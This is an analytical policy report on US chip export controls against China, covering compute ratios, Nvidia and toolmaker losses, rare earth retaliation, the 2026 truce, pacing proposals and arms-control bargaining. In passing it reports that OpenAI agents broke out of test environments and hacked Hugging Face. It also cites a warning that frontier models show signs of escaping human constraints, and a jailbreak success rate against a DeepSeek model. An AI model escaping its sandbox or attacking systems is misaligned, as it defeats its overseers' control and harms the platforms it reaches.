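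In robotics, China benefits from factories that already make batteries, motors and sensors for electric cars. The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Robotics is also a main target of a $138 billion state venture fund. American companies are ahead in self-driving cars and in the AI models that control robots, but Chan thinks they may struggle to manufacture on China's scale.

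If Brookings is right, China could get more economic value from slightly worse models, and chip controls would do little to prevent it. The controls may still slow China's development of the most capable models, which is their purpose. They could also limit the wider use of AI more than Brookings' argument suggests, because running AI in every factory and office takes a great many chips.

### A short delay or a lasting one

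Suppose the controls halve China's supply of compute at first, but also make the supply grow faster each year than it would have without them. If g is the extra annual growth, China returns to the level it would have reached anyway after t years:

t = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

That takes about seven years with 10% extra growth, just under four with 20%, and less than two with 50%. From then on, China has more compute than it would have had without the controls, and most of it comes from suppliers that the US can't cut off.

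Nobody can observe g directly, but if the controls were producing a stronger rival, Huawei's output would rise as a share of Nvidia's. That share is about 4% now, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay roughly four years behind until 2030. China's official count of its AI computing power grew about 2.5-fold (146%) in the year to September 2026. If leading American developers' compute grows 4.5-fold a year, as the lag formula assumes, China is still falling behind, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

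A leading Chinese model pre-trained entirely on Chinese chips would be another sign that restrictions are speeding up Chinese innovation, provided it trailed the American frontier by no more than its predecessors did. Several such models in a row, from companies that also have to serve customers, would be stronger evidence than one because they would show that China can keep doing this.

Chinese companies' purchases are even more informative. In October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered $35 billion worth of export-compliant Nvidia chips, which they would not have done if they had come to prefer Huawei's. Foreign customers have no quota to meet, so large export sales without heavy subsidies would be the best evidence that protection had produced a real competitor. Huawei has postponed its exports for now.

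## The costs of decoupling and Chinese retaliation

Under export controls, American companies lose Chinese customers, and China can retaliate by withholding materials they need. So far the lost sales have been small compared with investment in AI, though large for some suppliers. Retaliation has had more effect on US policy. In autumn 2025, after China threatened to restrict rare earth exports worldwide, the US government suspended one of its export controls.

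### What Nvidia has lost

When the US government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and parts it had made or ordered for China and could no longer sell. Much of that loss came from the government changing the rule without notice, since Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the earlier version. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) puts the company's net income at $65.3 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, or about $5 billion a week, which is more than the entire charge.

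Nvidia has lost more in forgone sales. China accounted for about 13% of its revenue in the year to January 2025. The same share of the $115.8 billion it reported for the October 2026 quarter would be about $15 billion, but its licensed sales of Hopper chips to China came to $2.4 billion. The difference of almost $13 billion a quarter probably overstates the cost, because AI chips are scarce and Nvidia can sell other customers most of the chips that China doesn't get. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, Nvidia expects $130 billion in the next quarter without any data center computing sales to China. Adjusted for the extra week in that quarter, the forecast implies growth of about 4%.

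The loss would hurt more if the chip shortage ended. Nvidia would then need Chinese customers, but many of them would already have moved their software to Huawei's chips.

Companies that make chipmaking tools are more exposed. China accounted for roughly a third of sales at Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in fiscal 2025. A toolmaker that loses a Chinese chip factory as a customer can replace those sales only if someone builds or expands a factory elsewhere. The AI boom is leading chipmakers to do a lot of this, which should soften the loss.

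### American suppliers of blacklisted companies

Many suppliers can't replace Chinese customers as easily as Nvidia can. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) measured what happens to American companies when BIS puts their Chinese customers on one of its restricted lists. They identified 732 listed Chinese organizations by hand and used a database of business relationships to find their American suppliers. They then compared each supplier, from three years before a listing to three years after, with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China, but not to anyone on the lists.

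| Outcome for affected American suppliers | Change |
|---|---|
| Relationships ended with Chinese customers not on the lists | 50% to 75% more |
| New Chinese customers | 60% to 68% fewer |
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by 25% of its average |
| Employees | Down 6.6% |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| Share price within 20 days, adjusted for the market | Down 2.5% |

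The suppliers pulled back from Chinese customers that BIS hadn't listed, probably because they feared that those customers would resell to listed ones or be listed themselves. They didn't find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to make up for the ones they lost. Banks also gave the suppliers smaller term loans at higher interest rates. The listed Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers didn't change significantly.

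The study's best-known figure, a $130 billion loss in the suppliers' market value, comes from multiplying an average loss of $857 million by 156 companies. If that average loss is about 2.5% of a company's value, the average company was worth some $34 billion, so a few very large companies probably account for much of the total. The $130 billion is also a one-time fall in what investors thought the companies were worth, so it isn't comparable to a year's sales.

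There are two reasons for caution in applying these results to AI chips. The share price data cover listings from 2010 to 2022, so they include blacklistings such as Huawei's but almost nothing from the October 2022 controls, which restrict products regardless of the buyer. Crosignani and colleagues also excluded from their yearly estimates 17 cases in which a customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's shares most. This exclusion makes finding large effects more likely, although they report similar but less precise results with those cases included.

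### Do lost sales reduce research?

Critics worry more about what the lost profits would have paid for than about the losses. CEPA, a Washington think tank on European policy, argues that the controls are "depriving US firms of the revenue needed to keep their lead". Its evidence on American companies is the New York Fed study, which is also the basis of CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, so the two don't provide independent support. The study's main results don't cover research spending. The closest measure in the study was capital spending, which didn't fall significantly. Crosignani and colleagues took this to mean that the controls had barely changed the suppliers' long-term investment opportunities.

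Nvidia shows no sign of being short of money for research. Its research budget rose from $7.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later, while export controls were tightening. Last quarter it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, more than twice the roughly $11 billion it expects to spend next quarter on all operating expenses, including research.

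The argument is stronger for toolmakers, which typically spend 10% to 15% of their revenue on research. If China's quota for domestic tools moved $13 billion a year of purchases to Chinese suppliers, and foreign toolmakers cut research in proportion, their research spending would fall by $1.3 billion to $2 billion a year. That would matter because each generation of machines is harder to build than the last. However, Beijing set the quota and would probably keep it even if Washington lifted the controls.

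### Why minerals give China leverage

China's power over gallium, germanium and rare earths comes from refining rather than from having the only deposits. Most gallium is a by-product of turning bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminum, and much germanium is a by-product of refining zinc. A new supplier therefore has to add recovery equipment to a plant built for another purpose, and low Chinese prices have long made that unattractive. Rare earths are 17 metals so chemically similar that separating them takes hundreds of steps. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) cites an S&P Global estimate that China had 91% of the world's rare earth refining capacity in 2024.

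Manufacturers need only small quantities of gallium, germanium and heavy rare earths, but often have no good substitute. International Business Times' *China Gives US Chipmakers Two-Month Lifeline* (2026) reports that gallium is used in radar, high-frequency communications and power electronics, and germanium in infrared imaging. Heavy rare earths keep the magnets in car motors and guided weapons working at high temperatures.

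| Date | China's measure |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | Requires licenses to export gallium and germanium |
| December 2023 | Requires licenses for some graphite |
| September 2024 | Requires licenses for antimony and some superhard materials |
| December 2024 | Bans sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US, with stricter checks on graphite |
| February 2025 | Requires licenses for tungsten, indium and three other metals |
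| April 2025 | Requires licenses for seven rare earths and magnets that contain them |
| October 2025 | Announces licenses for five more rare earths and for some goods made abroad |

The chip controls caused only some of this retaliation. The December 2024 ban was clearly a response to them, since it came one day after BIS announced its controls on HBM. But China imposed the February and April 2025 measures in response to new American tariffs. The April measure did the most immediate damage. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week that May because it couldn't get enough magnets.

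### The rules of October 2025

On September 30, 2025, BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which immediately covered thousands of companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. The rule added together the stakes of all blacklisted owners, so it would cover a business if two blacklisted companies each owned a quarter of it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

Nine days later, China announced rules that copied the US method of controlling goods made abroad. A manufacturer in Germany, for example, would have needed Beijing's permission to sell certain magnets to a third country if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. Chinese officials would have reviewed exports case by case when the rare earths were for making logic chips at 14 nanometers or below, for making the most advanced memory chips, or for AI with military potential. In principle, Beijing could have delayed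 materials for almost any advanced chip factory in the world.

Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, then met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on October 30. China suspended the October rules for a year, along with the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It also agreed to issue general licenses for these minerals, rare earths and graphite. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs concluded that this effectively removed some controls in place since 2023. That may be true for ordinary trade, but Beijing can still withdraw a general license. EconoTimes notes that controls on seven heavy rare earths remain in force.

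The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and its port fees on Chinese ships, and reduced tariffs, but it kept its controls on AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and lithography machines. China's leverage therefore stopped a new export restriction but didn't reverse the ones that matter most for AI.

### The truce in late 2026

Both sides have extended the truce, but only briefly. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported China's extension on November 9, the day before the rare earth rules would have returned. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule the same day, and both suspensions now run until January 10, 2027. The ban on gallium, germanium and antimony has a separate deadline. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported on November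 24 that Beijing had postponed the ban until January 27.

Trump and Xi's hour-long meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, their third of the year, changed little. China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) found no tariff changes, and a longer meeting that day with President Putin of Russia also produced no agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on AI safety and more Chinese purchases of American farm goods. Even if that is right, an AI safety agreement wouldn't change what either country may export. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, shortly before the truce expires.

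The two governments find it much easier to agree on goods that neither considers strategic. In September they published lists of products, worth about $30 billion on each side, that would get lower tariffs. The Chinese goods include fireworks, soccer balls and Christmas ornaments (Chan and Leung, 2026, *US and China release reciprocal $30 billion product lists for tariff cuts*). The lists leave out chips, electric vehicles and batteries.

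The truce has held despite new American restrictions. BIS issued its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and by November 24 the United States had also blacklisted Megaspeed and a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to headlines in International Business Times. China extended its mineral suspension that same day. Beijing may consider the truce too valuable to break over these measures, or it may be saving its response for January. Renewing the suspension for only two months at a time lets it keep threatening to end it while giving up little.

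### Could China slow American AI?

AI hardware uses minerals mostly in the equipment around the processor. Optical links between servers use lasers made from gallium or indium compounds, fiber-optic cables contain germanium, and some power supplies use gallium. Hard drives, cooling fans and the motors in chipmaking machines use rare earth magnets. The metals are such a small part of the cost that a company paying $40,000 for an Nvidia chip would hardly notice if the price of gallium tripled. Companies can also stockpile small quantities. In a complete cutoff, however, no one could build enough new refining capacity within a few months at any price.

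The formula that relates compute to delay can also estimate how much a cutoff would shrink the American lead. If American compute stopped growing for six months while algorithms remained shared, the lead would shrink by about two months if China's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, or by three and a half if it grew 4.5-fold. That is a serious loss when the lead is about seven months. It is also close to a worst case, since chipmakers would have to exhaust their stocks and find no other source. Carmakers and weapons manufacturers would probably run short well before AI developers did.

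Beijing is trying to expand its export controls. In early November it proposed curbs on AI technology, among other fields, according to China Briefing. But such controls can backfire on China, just as chip controls can on the United States. Liu and colleagues cite a study that found China's 2010 cuts to its rare earth export quotas encouraged new supply and innovation in other countries. The effect was slow, as China still had 91% of rare earth refining capacity 14 years later. The United States has a strong reason to build its own refineries during the truce, although they won't be ready by January.

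### Allies and scientists

Allied companies can gain from American controls until their own governments adopt similar ones. Crosignani and colleagues found that revenue rose at non-American suppliers of blacklisted Chinese companies, especially suppliers in allied countries. ASML, for example, sold more machines to Chinese customers for years before the Dutch government restricted some of its exports. When an ally matches the American rules, its companies lose both their old Chinese business and the business they took from American companies. That explains some of the Dutch resistance to the MATCH Act.

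Japan and South Korea have a lot at stake too. China accounted for about two-fifths of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2025. South Korean memory makers can sell HBM elsewhere for now because demand exceeds supply. But Samsung and SK Hynix also own large memory factories in China and need American permission to equip them. The US government decided in August 2025 to end their open-ended permission and later replaced it with annual approvals, which make it hard to plan factories that last 20 years.

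The dispute over Nexperia shows how the US and China can both hurt an ally at once. Nexperia makes simple chips in Europe and packages most of them in China. The chips cost a few cents each and have almost nothing to do with AI, but car factories can't run without them. Nexperia belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, which was on the American blacklist, and the Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to Nexperia. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government took emergency powers over the company, citing fears that its chief executive would move technology and production to China. Beijing responded by blocking exports of the chips packaged there. Carmakers began to run short within weeks, and Honda cut production in North America. China later allowed exports for civilian use, and in November Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule and the Dutch government suspended its order.

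Scientific cooperation has also suffered. The number of papers coauthored by American and Chinese scientists grew for decades but began to fall around 2020. Export controls are only part of the cause, along with the pandemic and American investigations of researchers. In AI, the United States has more to lose than it once did because Chinese institutions now produce much more of the leading research. Americans can still read their published work, but they lose the unpublished knowledge that collaborators share.

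### Who pays

Estimates of the wider cost depend mostly on how broad the controls are. Before the chip controls, ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank, estimated that an overly restrictive list of controlled technologies would cost American companies $14.1 billion to $56.3 billion in exports over five years and put 18,000 to 74,000 jobs at risk. The upper export estimate, about $11 billion a year, is less than 2% of the roughly $670 billion that America's largest technology companies are expected to spend on computing clusters in 2026.

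A country can also gain from controls that harm its own companies. Crosignani and colleagues cite a 2024 model by Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman in which comprehensive restrictions on semiconductors could raise welfare in the country that imposes them. The model allows for technology transfer, in which buyers learn from what they import and may become competitors. The result therefore depends on how much buyers learn and how fast they would have learned it anyway, which supporters and critics of the controls disagree about.

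Most of the companies that lose money because of the controls don't benefit from them. American AI developers benefit because they face weaker Chinese competitors and can buy chips that might otherwise have gone to China. The costs fall on toolmakers, suppliers of blacklisted companies, those suppliers' employees, and firms in allied countries. Chinese retaliation also imposes costs on carmakers and defense companies that have no part in the AI race. Crosignani and colleagues suggest pairing controls with policies that create domestic demand for the restricted products. The AI boom has created that demand for Nvidia's products without government help, but it did not do the same for a company that made radio parts for Huawei.

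## What a lead of months is worth

If the restrictions work and Chinese models stay seven months or more behind American ones, the United States could use those months to strengthen its defenses, try to extend its lead, or slow down to make its own AI safer. It can't fully do all three, because slowing down uses up some of the lead.

CSIS describes a belief among planners that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) will begin a "hundred-year dynasty". Lawfare objects that AI development, unlike the race to the Moon, has no finish line, and that weapons have usually spread quickly to any rival able to build them. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union still blockaded Berlin during that time.

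### Cyber and military uses

A lead of months is most clearly valuable in computer security. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, reports that Firefox used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Those bugs will stay fixed after Chinese models catch up, so the benefit can outlast the lead. But defenders have to finish their fixes before the lead ends, which scaling01 forecasts will happen about 11 months after the launch of Mythos Preview. Many hospitals and utilities take longer than that to replace old software.

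The military value is harder to judge. Anthropic expects a government to field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". That may be true of a software update for drones already in service, but a new weapon needs testing, purchasing and training. Skeptics conclude that a few months can't matter when armies take years to adopt anything. That isn't quite right, because the rival's army is slow too:

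duration of advantage = lead + rival's adoption time − own adoption time

If the United States has a seven-month lead and both countries take two years to adopt a capability, the United States fields it seven months earlier. If China takes only 18 months, the US advantage shrinks to one month. If China takes 12, it fields the capability five months before the United States does. Each month that faster procurement cuts from US adoption is therefore worth as much as a month added to the lead, and China has no control over US procurement.

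In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in AI models becomes military domination, and why models should count for more than manufacturing, energy or logistics. Anthropic says China's military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, so some military work evidently doesn't need the best model.

The number of AI systems a country can run may matter for longer than having the best one. Parrack argues that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China, enough to put several defenders against every Chinese attacker. Chip controls protect that advantage even when they don't lengthen China's lag.

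### Whether a lead compounds

The case for controls becomes much stronger if AI takes over AI research. CNAS (2025) expects a country with more compute to run more experiments, find better methods and pull further ahead. Rhodium Group considers the effect of this recursive self-improvement the central question of the debate. Self-improvement could give the leader a decisive advantage, or its effects could arrive gradually.

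Faster research can widen the gap in ability between the best American and Chinese models without lengthening the lag in time. Suppose China is seven months behind when AI triples the speed of American research. China gets equally good AI seven months later, and by then American developers have made progress that would previously have taken 21 months. China then makes the same progress in seven months, because its research has tripled in speed too. The lag is still seven months, but the gap in ability is three times as large.

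The lag grows only if China takes longer than the US did to advance from the same level of capability, and a shortage of compute could cause this. Parrack estimates that an American developer with 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart would do research about 1.9 times as fast. That is close to the square root of 3.5, since doubling the number of experiments doesn't double the number of discoveries. If the American developer took a year to move between two levels of capability, the Chinese one would take almost 23 months, and a seven-month lag would grow to about 18 months.

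Anthropic builds two scenarios for 2028 on this kind of reasoning.

| | Washington closes the gaps in its controls | Washington leaves them open or loosens the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 12 to 24 months behind, and falling further back | A few months behind |
| Cybersecurity | American and allied defenders shut out Chinese hackers | Chinese hackers get into more critical systems |
| World market | China sells AI mainly to a few autocracies | Cheap Chinese AI spreads, especially in poorer countries |
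| Rules for AI | Democracies set them | Authoritarian governments help shape them |

Anthropic would benefit commercially from the first scenario. The lower end of its 12-to-24-month range is plausible anyway. Rhodium Group estimated how many times as much compute the United States would have as Chinese companies under two policies:

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
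|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |
| Deals with China | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Strict enforcement would double the ratio in 2027 from 6 to 12. By the lag formula, that would add 3 to 5.5 months, bringing the lag to about 10 to 12 months. A lag of 24 months would require a ratio of at least 50, about three times the highest in Rhodium Group's estimates. The upper half of Anthropic's range therefore depends on compounding, ending distillation, or both.

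Compounding may be weaker than Anthropic expects. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find good evidence of rapid progress toward automated AI research, but are less sure how much that automation would speed up improvements in AI's capabilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organizations will determine how quickly AI's effects occur, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

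Research contains both kinds of task, and the slower ones limit the total speed. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, the speedup is:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, research as a whole goes 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make research only five times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 20%. Gains can therefore compound and still reach a limit, unless AI learns to do nearly all of the work. Anthropic assumes in its scenarios that it soon will, while Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence.

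### Slowing down while staying ahead

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used it to make models reliably follow human intentions. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the plan, which seeks coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Safety has thus become an argument for the controls because, in Rhodium Group's summary, the United States can slow down only if China does too.

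Parrack makes the most detailed case that the United States can afford it. Pacing here means doing frontier research below maximum speed, for example by capping the compute spent on it, while continuing to sell and use AI. The argument has five steps:

1. Racing is slower than it looks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have cost OpenAI weeks to months.
2. A lead that China can steal isn't a real lead. American developers aren't on track to protect their models from foreign governments, and pacing would give them time to do so.
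3. The lasting American advantage is compute, at about nine to one, and more compute means faster research.
4. An American developer could therefore match Chinese research with a fraction of its chips, or spend twice as much compute on research as China and still pull ahead. The rest could go to safety and security.
5. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched it, the United States would have 17 times as much left for everything else: (9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 17.

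One of Parrack's three objections is that China might pool its compute when American companies can't. China's top five developers together would still have less compute than one average top American developer. But half of all the compute that Chinese companies own or rent would come to about a million B300-equivalents, and the average top American developer would need almost three-quarters of its chips to match that. Several American companies could easily match it together, but Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between them would be legally difficult without government help.

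The export controls might also fail while the United States is going slowly. This is the most serious objection, because the whole argument depends on compute. In Rhodium Group's worst case, the ratio of American to Chinese compute falls to three by 2030. By Parrack's rough rule, American research could still go 1.7 times as fast as Chinese research, so a gradual failure would leave time to speed up again. But Washington would have to notice the failure in time, and CSIS warns that the United States may discover major Chinese advances one to two years late, a delay longer than the whole lead.

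Finally, the United States might lose its lead by accident. Faster research should let it catch up, and its much larger number of AI workers would partly protect it in the meantime. This argument is weakest if AI progress compounds strongly, because a better Chinese model would then speed up Chinese research just when the United States needed to catch up.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping capabilities research at 15% of a developer's compute, with auditors verifying how the compute is used. The paper's example developer now uses 64% of its compute for that research. By the square-root rule, the cut would reduce its research speed by about half. That would roughly cancel the 1.9-fold US advantage, so the US lead would stop growing but would barely shrink.

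Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster, by a year. They think that is probably too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, goes further, arguing that making the risk very small would take many years. If the United States simply spent its lead while China kept its present pace, the slowdown could last:

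time available = lead / (1 − American speed ÷ Chinese speed)

With a seven-month lead, the US could halt AI development for seven months, or continue at half China's speed for 14, before China caught up. That might be enough time for Amodei's plan, but it is far too short for Lifland's, which is why Lifland thinks safety probably requires an agreement with China.

Some Chinese progress comes from copying American models, so China would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly. This reduces how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may contribute a lot to Chinese models and is relatively easy to reduce. Ordinary safety rules would also delay the United States much less than a slowdown would. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarizes an argument by Astral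 Codex Ten that such rules add 1% to 2% to the cost of training. By the lag formula, losing 2% of its compute would set the United States back three to five days.

In AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), Hal Brands also thinks the United States can slow down, but he insists that it get serious about securing matching restraint from China.

### How a lead could provoke a conflict

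The belief that a small lead will become decisive also makes that lead dangerous. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to gain permanent dominance, they would have a reason to act first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect countries in that position to sabotage their rival's AI projects. The sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and escalate to physical attacks on data centers. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could keep the peace, because no country would seek dominance if its rivals were sure to stop it.

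RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) questions whether such threats would be stabilizing. Nuclear deterrence differs because the victim retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas a saboteur would have to act beforehand, on a guess about how close a rival was to something nobody has built. Arnold (2025) names this difficulty in the title *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. If recursive self-improvement arrives gradually, as Rhodium Group describes it, there is no obvious red line to enforce. Data centers are in danger of attack even without the doctrine, as when Iran struck two Amazon data centers in March 2026.

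A related worry is that a war over Taiwan or a blockade of the island would stop most of the supply of Nvidia's chips, which TSMC makes there. China would have less to lose because export controls already keep the best chips from it. If American compute stopped growing for a year while China's continued to grow, the American lead would shrink by four to seven months.

That is a weak reason to start a war. China would also lose the Taiwanese-made chips it smuggles and rents, and the wider economic and military damage would be enormous. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is decades older than the chip controls, and CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) found that Xi's warnings about the island in May were largely consistent with past ones. China would be more tempted to attack if its leaders came to believe both that AI would decide the balance of power and that they were losing.

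Some critics think talk of a race makes such beliefs more likely. Babic and Wong (2026) call the "AI race" a misnomer and criticize Amodei for promoting safety at home and an arms race abroad. Their criticism applies more to Anthropic's scenarios than to its call for a slower pace, though Anthropic wants both.

### What Chinese officials say about the danger

In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The party doesn't print such warnings there casually, so some officials evidently take the danger seriously. Even so,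 Beijing might not accept limits on Chinese AI.

CFR thinks the Chinese government probably wouldn't make robust AI safety commitments and keep them, though it has long wanted a dialogue on the subject. CSIS thinks Beijing wants to head off new export controls, which may be another motive for talking. Chinese developers also have a poor safety record. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

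Distrust extends beyond AI. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts an exchange with a counterpart in Beijing, who was told that the United States and the Soviet Union had eventually learned to coordinate on nuclear weapons and replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." A government that associates arms control with the losing side will be wary of signing an agreement while it is behind.

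### Bargaining chip or obstacle

The two governments have managed to make agreements about AI while the controls were in force:

- November 2024: Biden and Xi agree that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). Washington announces its controls on high-bandwidth memory the next month.
- September 2026: Trump and Xi agree to set up a safety channel (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).
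- November 2026: they agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Washington had restricted rented chips three days before they met.

Controls clearly don't prevent all cooperation. But these agreements required little of either country, because neither had to give up any capability. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) say they think neither country is ready to slow down, though the two countries have plenty to discuss.

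An agreement to slow down would be harder. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) explains why one country won't slow down alone. A simple game shows what each country would need to believe. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers are better for China.

| | United States slows down | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| China slows down | 4 | 0 |
| China races | 3 | 2 |

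If China thinks the United States will keep its word with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p to China and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so slowing down is better only if p is above two-thirds. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) similarly argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is constrained too, and that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without trust.

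Export controls have opposing effects on this game. They make racing less attractive to China because it has fewer chips to race with. If racing while the United States slows down were worth only 2, China could justify slowing down with just a 50% chance that Washington would keep its word. But controls also lower the value of an agreement that leaves them in place. If slowing down together were worth only 3, and racing while the United States slows down were still worth 3, China would prefer to race unless it were completely certain of American restraint. Salib and Goldstein (2026) similarly argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept an agreement that makes it permanently second, so the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual one.

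Controls can therefore help negotiations if Washington is willing to relax them in return for something. Current policy doesn't make clear whether it is. Amodei would keep the controls during the talks, and the White House has mostly traded them for commercial concessions. According to Fudan University, observers closely followed whether Jensen Huang would travel with Trump to the Beijing summit in May. He boarded the presidential plane at a refueling stop in Alaska. If Beijing thinks it can get chips by buying soybeans or waiting for the next president, it has less reason to accept limits on its AI in exchange for them.

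The United States would also have to choose carefully what to offer. Chipmaking tools would be valuable to China, but Washington couldn't take them back if China broke the agreement. Access to rented chips in American-run data centers would be easier to monitor and withdraw. Beijing might refuse for those reasons, as it did with most of the H200s.

Several groups want to start with less ambitious steps. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the two governments define urgent safety concerns and share research. The Institute for Progress recommends joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and early work on verification. Lifland wants the United States to pause first to show that it is serious, and then to slow China if negotiations fail.

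Verifying an agreement will get harder as China becomes more self-sufficient in chips. By ChinaTalk's count, almost half of the compute available to Chinese companies already comes from smuggled or Chinese-made chips, which no foreign supplier can reliably track. Export controls give Washington the most bargaining power while China still depends on foreign chips, so waiting for a larger lead before negotiating could weaken the US position.
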